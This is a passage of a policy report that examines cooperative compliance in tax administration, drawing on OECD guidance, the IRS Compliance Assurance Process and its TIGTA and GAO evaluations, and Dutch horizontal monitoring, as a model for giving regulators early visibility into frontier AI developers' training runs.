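# Cooperative compliance in tax administration as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

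## How cooperative compliance works and why AI regulators might want it

Under cooperative compliance, a large company discloses its tax risks to the tax authority early and fully. In return, the authority tells the company early how it will treat those risks, and checks it less heavily afterwards. The United States and the Netherlands began such schemes in 2005, and Australia, South Africa and the United Kingdom have introduced their own. *Tax Morale II*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that 53 of 101 developing countries in a survey of tax administrations say they offer such a programme to large taxpayers, though the label covers quite different arrangements in different countries.

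Cooperative compliance schemes address the problem that a company knows its own affairs while the tax authority learns of them late. Governments face the same problem when they try to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

In tax, the delay comes from the traditional audit, which starts after the company has filed its return. The OECD's *Study into the Role of Tax Intermediaries* (2008) describes the effect of this delay during the boom in marketed avoidance schemes that began in the 1990s. An adviser would find a combination of facts and legal analysis that produced an unexpectedly small tax bill and sell it to clients, and competitors would copy it. The returns that might have revealed the scheme often arrived a year or two after the transactions and contained little more than figures. In many countries, companies had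 no duty to explain how they had reached those figures or which ones were doubtful. Officials needed time to understand the scheme, and legislators needed more time to change the law. Advisers were sometimes selling the next version before the authority had responded to the last.

Releasing an AI model to the public is roughly equivalent to filing a tax return. Outsiders can test the model from then on, but by that point the developer has chosen its size and data, spent the money, and probably used the model internally for some time. Regulators lack early visibility, meaning knowledge of the model before the developer finishes it, uses it internally or releases it. Some jurisdictions now require developers to report on their models, but the law has to specify in advance what they must report. Cooperative compliance is an attempt to obtain the information that these requirements leave out.

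### The tax bargain, step by step

Each case starts with the company's disclosure. Under the OECD's standard, the company should volunteer any transaction or position whose tax treatment is materially uncertain, and anything the authority has publicly named as a concern. It does this in real time, so a group planning to move its patents to a foreign subsidiary, for instance, would tell the authority before signing the contracts. Disclosure isn't of much use after the company files its return. Companies asked for detailed rules on what they had to disclose, but the study team refused because, it said, you cannot build a relationship of trust on detailed rules.

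Officials then ask questions, and the company must answer fully enough for them to judge how much the issue matters. The two sides may still disagree, and the company keeps its right to go to court. But the OECD's team expected officials to treat persistent disagreement about the law as a sign of risk, so a company that values its low-risk rating has some reason to give way on points it might have won.

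The authority then gives the company certainty by stating early how it will treat the matter, and the company can rely on that statement. Large companies told the OECD's team that they wanted certainty more than anything else from a tax authority, and wanted it quickly. Their finance directors and audit committees have to manage uncertain tax liabilities and explain them to shareholders.

An Australian example shows how strongly the demand for tax certainty can encourage disclosure, without relying on promoters' goodwill. The Australian Taxation Office offered "product rulings" on mass-marketed investment schemes. According to the office, investors became unwilling to put money into schemes without a ruling, so promoters had to show it their schemes before they could sell them.

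The company's other reward is lighter checks. An authority cannot audit everything, so it sends its auditors where it sees risk, and an open company looks less risky. Joining is legally voluntary, but a company that stays out can expect more audits because officials know less about it, which puts some pressure on companies to join.

The 2008 study says little about removing a company for breach. It says that an agreement could set out how either side may end it, and that both sides should know the consequences of failing to keep their commitments. In most cases the consequence is a return to traditional audit, which is a penalty only if traditional audits are thorough enough for a company to want to avoid them.

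### From good relations to checked controls

The 2008 study called all this the "enhanced relationship" and contrasted it with a "basic relationship" in which each side does only what the law requires. A team from the British tax authority and the OECD's secretariat wrote it after the heads of tax administrations met in Seoul in 2006 and expressed alarm about aggressive tax planning. The enhanced relationship is weak because it relies on trust. A tax director can be frank and still not know what a subsidiary has done, and a frank director can leave. The team mentioned that a company should consider whether its internal tax processes were robust enough, but as one item among several.

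Five years later, the OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* (2013) reviewed how the schemes had worked in practice and adopted the present name. It moved the tax control framework, a company's internal system for finding, recording and correcting its tax risks, to the centre as an objective basis for trust. In a working framework, the tax department might review large contracts before anyone signs them, staff might keep a log of doubtful positions, and someone might regularly check the sales tax on a sample of invoices. An outsider can check all of these. The report calls the result "justified trust" (quoted in Nevius, 2013, *OECD releases framework for co-operative tax compliance*), meaning trust that rests on evidence the authority has checked.

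The 2013 report also concluded, from a survey of 21 tax administrations and talks with business, that the schemes had proved their value by resolving issues faster and raising more revenue. That conclusion was too strong. *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022) points out that authorities adopted the approach without thoroughly assessing its effect on revenue or compliance. Three of its four authors work for the Dutch tax authority, so the criticism is not hostile.

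The third report, the OECD's *Co‑operative Tax Compliance* of 2016, is a guide to building and testing the frameworks. It sets out six building blocks: a tax strategy that the board owns, application of that strategy to all the company's transactions, clear assignment of responsibility, written governance rules, regular testing, and assurance to outsiders that the system works. It also covers materiality, the size below which an error does not matter. A multinational's financial auditor sets that threshold for the whole group's accounts, but a sum that is trivial for the group may be a large part of the tax due in one country. According to a summary by Regfollower, a news service on tax regulation, tax authorities should review a company's own tests of its controls, along with its records. Officials therefore spend less time on individual transactions and more on the controls meant to catch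 errors in them.

Real-time discussion needs skilled officials, and the OECD now describes cooperative compliance as better suited to be an end point than a starting point, because it needs some trust before it can build more. When multinationals were asked to rank 25 measures that would improve tax certainty, they put cooperative compliance programmes between 19th and 21st. The OECD attributes this to the need for existing trust, but another possible explanation is that companies like the certainty and dislike what they must do in return.

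### Why persuasion might work

According to Siglé and colleagues, the cooperative approach is pragmatic rather than academic, and its designers mostly left its logic implicit. Two bodies of theory come closest to providing an explicit one.

Responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992, starts from the premise that companies have mixed motives. Calculating companies will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that punishes from the outset antagonises companies that meant to comply and spends its time in court. The regulator should therefore begin with persuasion, escalate when a company makes no genuine effort, and ease off when it cooperates again. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) shows the pyramid of responses that the Australian tax office built on this idea. Education and dialogue form the base,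 followed by real-time enquiries, audits, prosecution and, at the top, prison. Officials rarely need to resort to prison, but taxpayers know that it is possible.

Cooperative compliance follows the tit-for-tat strategy from game theory, in which a player cooperates first, retaliates against cheating, and forgives when the cheating stops. The strategy works only if the regulator can detect cheating. Rewarding openness with fewer audits weakens that ability, so the control framework has to make up for the missing audits.

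Field staff can also undermine the approach. Braithwaite recounts research by Vivienne Waller on Australian tax officers who visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check registration details and build a working relationship. The officers were unsure whether they should also look out for suspicious behaviour. The dealers did not believe the stated reason, since the government already had the details, and in some cases what the officers saw led to enforcement. Designers of a disclosure scheme have to decide in advance what the authority may do with the information it receives.

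The slippery slope framework, a psychological model set out in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008), explains tax compliance by two variables. Power is the taxpayer's belief that the authority can detect and punish evasion, and trust is the belief that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. Either can produce high compliance, but power produces enforced compliance, which rests on fear and lasts only as long as the fear does, while trust produces voluntary compliance. Each matters most when the other is low. The slope is slippery because the two interact. If trust falls, a taxpayer takes a routine audit as an accusation and feels entitled to hide more, the authority audits harder, and trust falls again, in a decline that takes much longer to reverse.

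A fair amount of evidence supports the distinction. *Cooperative Tax Compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014) reviews a survey of taxpayers in Austria, Britain and the Czech Republic in which trust predicted voluntary cooperation (standardised coefficient 0.29) and power hardly did (0.06), while power predicted enforced compliance (0.31). The paper also describes an experiment in Austria, Hungary, Romania and Russia. Participants read about a tax authority that was either trustworthy or not, and either powerful or not, and then said how honestly they would declare. In all four countries, stated honesty was highest when the authority was both trustworthy and powerful.

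But these are individuals, many of them self-employed or students, and much of the evidence is about what they say they would do. A multinational's tax department consists of professionals paid to manage the company's tax bill. It is unclear whether such a department feels trust in the relevant sense, and the same is true of a frontier developer's board of directors. Some evidence also points the other way. Siglé and colleagues cite Kubick and others (2017), who found that companies located close to their regional tax office were more aggressive in their tax planning, perhaps because they knew better how the office worked. A cooperative relationship could teach a company the same things.

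### What would count as capture

The more familiar worry about closeness is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of those they regulate instead of the public's. Dabner (2012) listed it among the conceivable risks of partnerships between tax authorities and tax practitioners, along with conflicts of interest and inconsistent treatment.

Regulatory capture is easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers use it to explain almost any regulatory failure. Their stricter definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A single over-generous settlement or an honest mistake does not meet that definition.

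Capture is hard to identify because the public interest is hard to define. Engstrom (2013) argues that any claim of capture includes a claim about what an uncaptured regulator would have done, which nobody can observe. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging regulators against the statute and treating capture as a matter of degree. This approach suits tax better than most fields because the law sets the amount due, but it is less suited to cooperative compliance, where companies bring precisely the cases in which the law is unclear.

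Carpenter and Moss give an example of poor evidence for regulatory capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is a forecast by one man with a stake in the outcome. Testimony from participants has its own bias. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), which covers 41 rules and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups in the same proceeding disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they used the same definition. The author hypothesized that the losers would be quicker to see capture.

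Convincing evidence in a cooperative scheme would be that officials more than once granted a member a treatment that the statute or their own published policy rules out, that they refused it to a comparable company outside the scheme, and that the member's pressure for it was documented in the files. Independent reviewers could supply Engstrom's missing comparison by deciding a sample of settled cases afresh, without knowing which companies were members. Friendly meetings and officials who later take jobs in industry are reasons to investigate, but they are not convincing evidence. A low rate of audit adjustments (corrections that auditors make to the declared tax) among members proves nothing either way, because the scheme promises members fewer checks, and auditors will therefore find less whether the companies are honest or the officials have stopped looking. Audits of randomly chosen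 members would help to distinguish between these explanations.

John Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. Tax confidentiality normally excludes third parties. Cooperative compliance schemes adopted the persuasion at the base of his regulatory pyramid but mostly omitted this safeguard.

### Where a regulator could look into a training run

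Taxpayers usually disclose a transaction with a date, but AI development has no single equivalent. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets them, from the main training on large amounts of data through the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. It takes months, and a regulator could learn something different at each stage.

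| Stage | What a regulator could learn | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Purpose, intended size, kinds of data, safety tests planned | Nearly everything, at low cost |
| Computing budget | Scale of the run, location and security of the chips | Size, timing, security before the start |
| Main training | Test results on intermediate versions | Pause, extra tests, stronger security |
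| Later training | Emerging skills, response to dangerous requests | Behaviour, safeguards, further training |
| Internal use | What staff let the model do, and what went wrong | Access, monitoring, the decision to release |
| Release | Final test results, real use by the public | Conditions of access, if the developer keeps the weights |

When planning a model, the developer trains smaller ones and extrapolates from them to decide how large the model should be and how much data it needs. These choices fix most of the computing budget. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in the main training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token (a piece of text) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With a trillion such parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who knew N and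 D could therefore estimate the scale of a run before it started. But scale is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, which even the developer does not know exactly at this stage.

During the main training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, mainly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Staff can test these checkpoints, and so could a regulator. The results tend to understate what the finished model can do, because a checkpoint has not yet had the later training, in which the model learns from example answers, ratings of its own answers, and trial and error on tasks with a checkable result. The later training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to use tools and carry out long tasks, so some of the abilities that worry regulators may appear only at this stage. Repeating the later training costs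 far less than repeating the main training, so an outsider's objection at this stage could still have some effect.

A company's own engineers and researchers often work with a new model before any customer does. The risk that someone steals the weights, or that the model does damage inside the developer's own systems, begins with this internal use, and a regulator who waits for the release will miss it. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. By contrast, a tax authority that discovers a scheme three years late can usually still collect the money, with interest.

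## United States: real-time tax audits since 2005

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, started its cooperative compliance program, the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), with 17 companies in March 2005. The IRS audits the very largest corporations every year, and those audits used to end years after the transactions they examined. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013) that a large corporation waited about 50 months on average between filing its return and the end of the audit. Appeals usually added another two or three years.

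In 2003, before it introduced the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), the IRS began closing old cases faster to clear its backlog. Some staff resisted. The drive also brought bad publicity, including concerns that audit teams had closed cases too early and missed significant issues, according to *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Under CAP, officials examine a company's transactions during the tax year and try to settle their treatment before the company files its return.

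### One company's year in CAP

The IRS (2026) took applications to join for 2027 until 30 October 2026 and will announce its decisions in February 2027. Applicants need assets of at least $10 million, and no investigation or lawsuit may limit the IRS's access to their tax records. Publicly traded companies must file the usual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. Privately held corporations have been eligible since the 2025 round, but they must supply quarterly accounts, as well as annual accounts with a clean opinion from an independent auditor. The IRS made no substantive changes to these terms for 2027, according to its *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2027 application period*.

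The company must also limit its backlog of open audits, because a team still working through earlier returns has little time for the current year. A new applicant may have no more than three tax years under audit on 1 January 2027. The IRS's *Compliance assurance process (CAP)*, a list of frequently asked questions, gives the example of a company with audits open for 2023 and 2024. The company qualifies if the audit team can finish both by the end of 2027. The team also screens the 2025 and 2026 returns, and if it decides to audit them, it must finish by the end of 2028 or the company may lose its place. Returning members may have only one open filed return and one unfiled return, with exceptions for matters such as a pending agreement on international pricing.

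Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a place. The IRS staff manual section *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP)* (2025) tells officials to consider how cooperative the company was in earlier audits, how well its internal controls work, and whether the IRS has enough staff. CAP members are therefore companies the IRS already regarded as cooperative, which complicates any comparison with other companies.

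Once accepted, the company signs a standard memorandum of understanding that covers one tax year. The 2025 version of the IRS's *CAP Memorandum of Understanding* sets out duties for both sides but states that it is "not a legally enforceable agreement". An account coordinator becomes the company's single contact at the IRS. At an opening conference, the two sides list issues and agree on materiality thresholds, the amounts above which the company must disclose an issue. The IRS makes the final decision on what it reviews.

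If the company sells a subsidiary on 10 June 2027, it has until 10 July to tell the account coordinator in writing. If some facts are still missing then, it has until 8 September to complete the disclosure, which must describe each step of the sale, the tax treatment the company proposes and the law it relies on. The IRS used to let companies disclose quarterly but concluded that this was too slow. Disclosure for the year closes at the end of March 2028, and officials may postpone reviewing anything disclosed later until after the company has filed its return.

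The IRS ordinarily has 90 days from full disclosure to reach a view, in this case until early December 2027, though managers can extend the period. If officials accept the company's treatment, they record it in a brief issue resolution agreement. If they reject it, they explain why, the company replies, and the dispute may go to fast-track settlement, in which an IRS appeals officer mediates. The company must take part if the IRS offers this. After that the company can still appeal in the ordinary way, but the memorandum lists "frequently filing claims or requesting Appeals consideration" among the grounds for expulsion.

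The IRS has little formal power within CAP before a company files its return. Officials normally ask for documents informally, and the manual allows a summons only after filing. To check what the company tells them, they read its filings with the securities regulator and compare its disclosures with Schedule UTP, a form on which large companies must list uncertain tax positions when they file. Several tax experts told GAO that a similar accounting rule, which requires companies to disclose uncertain positions in their financial statements, gave the IRS another check. A company that hid a doubtful position from its CAP team would also have to leave it out of these compulsory disclosures or risk exposure.

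### Completed transactions only

Under the OECD's standard, a company should disclose a transaction before it signs the contracts. Under CAP, the 30-day clock starts only when the transaction is complete, and the IRS's lawyers have advised CAP teams not to discuss the tax consequences of anything that future events could still change. The manufacturer must list the transactions it expects when it applies, which gives the IRS some notice. But the IRS won't tell it how it would tax the sale of the subsidiary until the sale is complete. The company must use a separate procedure, such as a request for a private ruling, to get the IRS's view on a planned transaction.

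The IRS explains this rule by stating that CAP does not put the agency in the business of giving tax advice. The rule also protects officials from being asked which of five versions of a deal would pass. The drawback is that the IRS first gives a view after the company has committed itself, so an objection can change how the company reports the sale but not the sale itself. CAP review still comes earlier than an audit that starts more than a year after filing.

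Some of the hardest issues also take longer than CAP's timetable allows. Officials and companies told GAO that these include research credits and transfer pricing, the prices that members of a corporate group charge each other across borders. The IRS now requires CAP members to submit special templates on transfer pricing, and may push a company towards an advance pricing agreement, a separate contract that fixes the pricing method for several years.

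### After the return: letters and checks

With the usual extension, the manufacturer files its 2027 return in October 2028. Within 30 days, an officer of the company must declare under penalty of perjury that it disclosed and resolved all material issues and reported them as agreed, or describe the exceptions. The IRS then sends one of two acceptance letters, depending on whether any issue is still unresolved on the 45th day after filing:

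- A full acceptance letter means that the company disclosed and resolved every material issue. The IRS will accept the return, provided the final check finds it consistent with the agreements and turns up nothing new.
- A partial acceptance letter covers the resolved issues only. The others go into an ordinary audit.

If a company breaks the terms of the memorandum, the IRS can end its membership with a termination letter before the company files its return. The two sides must first meet about the problem. If the meeting doesn't resolve it, the IRS sends a written notice, and the company has 30 days to fix it. After expelling a company, the IRS may audit its whole return in the traditional way.

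In 2013 the IRS issued acceptance letters at the end of the pre-filing stage. It now issues them after the return and the officer's declaration, so a member relies on its issue resolution agreements when it files. For large or controversial issues, the IRS may add a closing agreement, which legally binds both sides.

In a final joint review, the company shows officials where each resolved issue appears in the return. The IRS aims to finish within 60 days of filing if it has sent a full acceptance letter. If everything matches, the IRS ends the examination with a no-change letter, which this company would receive around the end of 2028. In fiscal 2012, traditional audits of the largest corporations ended on average almost 48 months after filing. At that pace, the audit of the same return would end in late 2032, not counting any appeal.

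Under the memorandum, if a company discloses an issue properly, the IRS decides not to review it, and the return reports it as disclosed, the IRS will generally leave it alone afterwards. The company is then nearly as safe as if the IRS had approved the issue. Account coordinators and company tax executives also told GAO that the risk of removal sometimes led companies to disclose more than they needed to. This is some evidence that the incentives encourage disclosure, though it comes from focus groups of people involved in the scheme. Over-disclosure also gives a busy team more to read.

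### Maintenance and bridge phases

A company that has completed at least one full CAP year and has few material issues may move to Compliance Maintenance. It must disclose as much as before, but the IRS reviews less of it. In 2013 some account coordinators worried that companies could "game" this phase because of the lighter review, and were unsure when they could send a company back. The IRS answered that a company whose risk changed would normally stay in the phase until the end of the year.

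The IRS later added a Bridge phase for the members with the lowest risk. A company in this phase stayed in the programme and signed the same memorandum, but for that year the IRS took no disclosures, reviewed no issues in advance and gave no assurance. Officials still had to look through the filed return for large, unusual or questionable items.

Bridge Plus replaced this phase from the 2024 cycle and became permanent for 2025. If our manufacturer were in Bridge Plus for 2027, it would send the IRS a package of documents by the end of April 2028, including a reconciliation of its accounts with its taxable income. A risk team would assess the package within 60 days. The company would submit a draft return 30 days before filing, and officials would check the draft against the package. If the filed return also matched, the company would get an acceptance letter. This kind of review takes few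 resources, but it happens shortly before filing and mainly tests whether the company's documents agree with one another. It suits companies the IRS already knows well, and newcomers can't start there.

### What the inspector general measured

TIGTA published its comparison of CAP with traditional audits in February 2013. It covered corporations with assets above $250 million whose cases closed in fiscal years 2007 to 2011. The IRS had by then made CAP permanent without doing such a comparison itself.

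| Average, fiscal 2007–2011 | CAP | Traditional audit |
|---|---|---|
| Returns closed over the five years (total) | 273 | 17,214 |
| Duration of the case | 23.9 months | 39.4 months |
| Part of that time after filing | 8.5 months | 39.4 months |
| IRS staff hours per return | 2,911 | 855 |
| Additional tax recommended per return | $8.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Additional tax recommended per staff hour | $2,939 | $8,448 |

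CAP was clearly faster than traditional audits. CAP audits are timed from a point during the tax year and traditional audits from the return's arrival, so companies' wait after filing fell by more than the difference in total duration. But CAP took more staff hours per return, about 4.5 times as many as a traditional audit in fiscal 2007, when only seven CAP cases closed, and about 3.4 times as many in fiscal 2011. Over that period, CAP's hours per return fell from 4,348 to 2,450.

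CAP looks about a third as productive when measured by revenue per hour, but this figure understates its productivity. Officials spent 77% of CAP hours before filing, and nobody measured the revenue from those hours. The additional tax in the table came mostly from issues that the two sides had failed to resolve in time, so more successful work before filing makes CAP look less productive. For example, if officials persuade a company in November to drop a doubtful claim worth $20 million in tax, the company files a correct return and the recorded gain is zero, but the hours still count against CAP.

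By a rough calculation from TIGTA's figures, CAP's 2,911 hours per return would have to yield about $24.6 million to match the traditional rate of $8,448 an hour. Officials recommended $8.6 million after filing, so their earlier work would have had to raise the tax on the average return by another $16 million, nearly twice the measured amount. That $16 million should include only tax that the company would not have declared anyway. Such an increase is possible, given the size of these companies, but neither TIGTA nor the IRS had any means of finding out. Dividing the additional tax by only the hours spent after filing gives CAP a higher rate than traditional audits, about $12,700 an hour, but leaves out three quarters of the work.

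The traditional figure is also biased, because it counts tax from examiners' recommendations, which companies can appeal. Tax that a company agrees to before filing is more certain to be collected than the same sum proposed by an examiner.

The IRS objected that the comparison was not meaningful because the companies differed in average size and the audits differed in type. TIGTA replied that both groups consisted almost entirely of corporations with at least $250 million in assets, and that separate comparisons by asset level, type of case and reason for audit showed similar patterns, but it published only the combined figures. GAO's data give the objection some support. About 88% of CAP cases were of the type that the IRS assigns to a whole team because of the company's size or complexity. The share was about 9% among all traditional audits of large corporations that closed in fiscal 2012,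 including audits of companies below TIGTA's threshold. CAP companies might therefore have needed more hours than average under either method. TIGTA's conclusion that the IRS had not shown CAP could free up staff is still sound, because the IRS had the burden of showing a saving.

TIGTA also asked why companies paid nothing for CAP. The IRS charged $50,000 for a pre-filing agreement, which settles a single issue in advance, and in fiscal 2011 the average agreement cost the agency $134,600. CAP could settle a whole return for free. Officials replied that auditing was the IRS's core job and that CAP helped the agency as well as the company. TIGTA accepted both points but recommended considering a fee. It was concerned that the IRS had a limited audit staff, and that time they spent giving certainty to cooperative volunteers was time they couldn't spend on companies that don't comply and would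 never volunteer.

### What the Government Accountability Office could not find out

Six months later, GAO tried to assess CAP against its official goals but could not because the records were inadequate. The IRS had set seven goals but no targets for any of them. It also had no measures for three of the goals: ensuring compliance, keeping audits up to date and resolving complex issues well.

The IRS had tried to measure compliance by comparing the taxes that CAP members paid with those of similar companies outside the program, and by looking for effects on members' effective tax rates. Both attempts were inconclusive because too many other things affect a company's tax. Random audits would have given a better answer, and the IRS has used them for other groups of taxpayers, but it had not tried them on large corporations because of the burden on the companies and the IRS.

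The remaining evidence was mostly participants' opinions. In the IRS's 2012 survey, 90% of the members who responded said their certainty about tax had increased at least somewhat, and 80% were satisfied with how CAP resolved issues. These answers are good evidence about certainty, which companies experience directly, but weak evidence about whether issues were resolved accurately, since a company would also be satisfied with an overly generous settlement.

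The data had gaps even where measures existed. Staff sometimes recorded work unrelated to CAP under the code for pre-filing hours, so TIGTA's figure for CAP hours may be too high. GAO could not reconcile two estimates of how long the average CAP case took. An internal IRS report put it at about 20 months, more than half of it after filing, while TIGTA had found about 24 months, more than half of it before filing. The IRS also kept no record of hours saved, so it could not show that any had gone to other audits.

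GAO also found that each issue resolution agreement stayed in the company's own file. Nobody compiled the agreements, so the IRS could not readily tell whether its teams were resolving the same issue in the same way for different companies. GAO reported no favouritism, but these records would not have revealed it. The IRS did review the quality of CAP casework, but only by testing whether teams followed procedure. Scores rose from 91.8% for tax year 2006 to 98% for 2009, and the share of cases reviewed fell from 100% to 17.8%.

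The IRS also lost some of the benefit of spotting new kinds of tax planning early. Officials who see transactions within weeks should notice a new scheme years before ordinary auditors do, and the IRS was able to give TIGTA a few examples of issues it had spotted through CAP. But account coordinators shared these findings informally, for instance with a local IRS lawyer, and GAO could not establish how widely the information spread. The public benefits from early knowledge mainly when it reaches people outside the team that handles one company.

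CAP was also very small. GAO counted 161 members for tax year 2012, or roughly one in 370 of the about 60,000 large corporate taxpayers that the IRS considered for audit. This section uses GAO's figure, though TIGTA counted 178 members for the same year. TIGTA's report also gives the number 161, but as the total number of companies that took part in the pilot at any time from tax year 2005 to 2011.

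### The promised evaluation and the closure of 2016

The IRS agreed to implement all of GAO's recommendations and promised a report on an evaluation of CAP by 30 June 2014. In June 2014 it completed a plan for the evaluation. According to GAO's later follow-up on its recommendations, the IRS intended to evaluate CAP every year from fiscal 2014. It does not appear to have published any of the results.

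The IRS cut its goals from seven to three and set measures and targets for each. One measure for improving compliance is the number of CAP cases and returns closed, which shows how much work the teams finished but very little about whether the companies paid the right tax. The IRS also made its electronic tool for recording issue resolution agreements compulsory and began sharing new issues on its internal website.

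The IRS had expected Compliance Maintenance to start freeing up staff in 2014, but its own analysis later showed that CAP had not produced the savings it had planned on. The IRS revised the program's goals in 2015 and 2020, and both times left out the aim of using saved resources to audit more companies. GAO closed its recommendation on reinvesting savings as not implemented, because there were none to reinvest.

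In August 2016 the IRS stopped admitting new members to CAP. It cited limited resources, budget constraints and a need to check that existing programmes fitted the strategy of its large-business division, in a notice reproduced in Tax Notes' *Real-Time Audit Program Closed to New Participants* (2016). CAP had 181 members at the time, according to The Trusted Professional's *IRS Closes Off Big Business Assistance Program to New Members*. Companies still clearing old audits to qualify had to wait.

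The Tax Executives Institute (TEI), which represents the tax managers of large companies, argued in 2017 that ending CAP without a replacement would be "a significant step backward" and would set the IRS apart from other advanced tax authorities. This is further evidence that companies valued the program, but it doesn't help establish whether the public gained as much as they did.

The IRS (2018) announced in August 2018 that CAP would continue, "after extensive review", with 169 members. The announcement included no figures on compliance or revenue from that review. The IRS reported that the staff of its large-business division had shrunk by more than 25% since the scheme began, while interest in CAP had grown. It had designed CAP partly to save staff, but was now restricting the scheme because it had too few. Most of the changes for 2019 rationed staff time. Companies had to submit a list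 of issues with their applications, the IRS set a 90-day goal for resolving an issue, and some of the lowest-risk members could go a year without review. The IRS also warned that staffing might in future limit the number of members or the issues it could address.

The IRS (2019) announced that new companies could apply for the 2020 tax year, for the first time since 2015. The tax advisers Horowitz, Bettge and colleagues noted in *US outbound* that the IRS paid particular attention to transfer pricing in the reopened scheme. In 2022 the IRS restored the rule that existing members could have no more than one filed return open.

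Staffing remains the obvious constraint. The total IRS workforce fell from 102,113 to 75,702 in about a year, according to mid-2025 figures in PBS's *Watchdog warns Trump's budget bill could complicate 2026 tax filing season*. They do not show how many of the departing staff worked on large companies. The IRS still surveys CAP members, and in its *LB&I CAP 2024 Cycle Customer Satisfaction Survey 2025* (2025) it asked them to rate the adequacy of CAP staffing, their certainty, and the burden on their tax departments. When it opened the 2027 round, the IRS again said CAP lets it focus its resources more effectively, although its own analysis had found no savings.

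## Netherlands: supervision by agreement

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, began its scheme in the same year as the IRS. In April 2005 the State Secretary for Finance, the junior minister responsible for tax, told parliament about a trial with some twenty very large companies. The authority then extended the scheme to medium-sized companies and, through their accountants and tax advisers, to small ones. It called the approach horizontal monitoring, in contrast to vertical supervision, in which officials demand information and check it from above. (Austria piloted a separate scheme with a similar name.)

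CAP covers only completed transactions, but a Dutch company in horizontal monitoring has to raise a planned transaction with the tax authority if it expects the authority might disagree about the tax. In this respect, the Dutch scheme is the closer model for a regulator that wants to learn about a training run while the developer can still change it.

### The covenant

Each member signs a covenant with the authority. Huiskers-Stoop and Gribnau (2019), in *Cooperative Compliance and the Dutch Horizontal Monitoring Model*, describe the seven steps of the original procedure. Officials profile the company, meet its management to discuss whether the scheme would suit it, and interview key staff to judge whether the company is willing and able to comply. The two sides then settle open disputes from earlier years and sign the covenant. They analyse the company's tax controls in detail and improve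 them only after signing, and the authority finally adjusts its supervision. A company could therefore hold a covenant while still building the controls that were supposed to justify it.

The covenant covers all national taxes, but it sets out how the company and the tax authority work together, not how much tax the company owes. The company promises to maintain controls and audits good enough to produce acceptable returns, to answer requests fully and as soon as possible, and to submit its view, "taken or to be taken", on relevant tax matters. Ordinary Dutch law does not require companies to submit such views. In return, the authority promises to give its interpretation quickly, considering the company's deadlines, to explain why it requests information, and to match its supervision to the quality of the company's controls.

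No statute sets up the scheme, so the authority relies on its general discretion over how to enforce tax law. Huiskers-Stoop and Gribnau nevertheless classify the covenant as a private contract that binds both sides, whereas the American memorandum expressly disclaims legal force. If officials delayed answering a question past an important deadline, the company could ask a civil court to order an answer, though a lawsuit would probably end the relationship.

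The court could not order a favourable answer. Huiskers-Stoop (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Horizontal Tax Monitoring*, points out that if a company dislikes the answer, it has to carry out its plan, wait for the tax assessment and object to that. If it drops the plan, it has nothing to object to. Officials can therefore stop a transaction by disapproving of it, without a court examining whether they had the law right. Huiskers-Stoop recommends allowing an objection to the answer itself, perhaps only where both sides agree to seek one.

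The authority keeps all its ordinary powers, including the power to demand records, audit and impose fines, but it reviews members' returns much less often than those of other companies. A member that engages in aggressive tax planning risks losing its covenant. Membership can also count against a company when the authority sets a fine, because a member may be blamed for deliberately withholding a relevant issue when a non-member would not be.

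### The client coordinator and the onion

The company's contact at the authority is a client coordinator, who works with specialists in particular taxes, auditing and debt collection. The coordinator is supposed to understand both the business and its tax return. Huiskers-Stoop and Gribnau quote the authority's guidance, under which officials trust a member by "knowing less" about the facts and figures but "knowing more" about the company.

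Officials decide how much to check using what they call the onion-skin model. The company's own controls form the innermost layer, followed by internal audit, the work of outside accountants and advisers, and finally the authority's own examination. The better the inner layers are, the less the authority has to do. For example, if a company already tests a sample of its invoices for the correct VAT, officials can examine how it runs the test and skip most of the invoices.

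Companies outside the scheme get much of this too. Officials apply the onion-skin model with or without a covenant, according to the Belastingdienst's guide to supervising large organisations, *Leidraad Toezicht Grote Ondernemingen* (2023). Verouden's *Horizontal monitoring/ Cooperative compliance* adds that every large Dutch taxpayer has a client coordinator, and that any taxpayer can ask for a preliminary consultation on an uncertain issue. Comparing members with non-members therefore measures what the covenant adds to an already fairly cooperative system, not what would happen if a country moved from purely traditional audits to cooperation.

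### What the Stevens Committee endorsed and what it could not find

In November 2011 the State Secretary appointed the five-member Committee Horizontal Monitoring Tax and Customs Administration to evaluate the scheme. The Rotterdam professor Leo Stevens chaired it, and one member, Lisette van der Hel, also worked for the tax authority. *Tax supervision* (2012), the committee's report, drew on round tables with companies, advisers, academics and officials, interviews with other Dutch regulators, and a survey sent to more than 3,500 tax staff, over 60% of whom responded.

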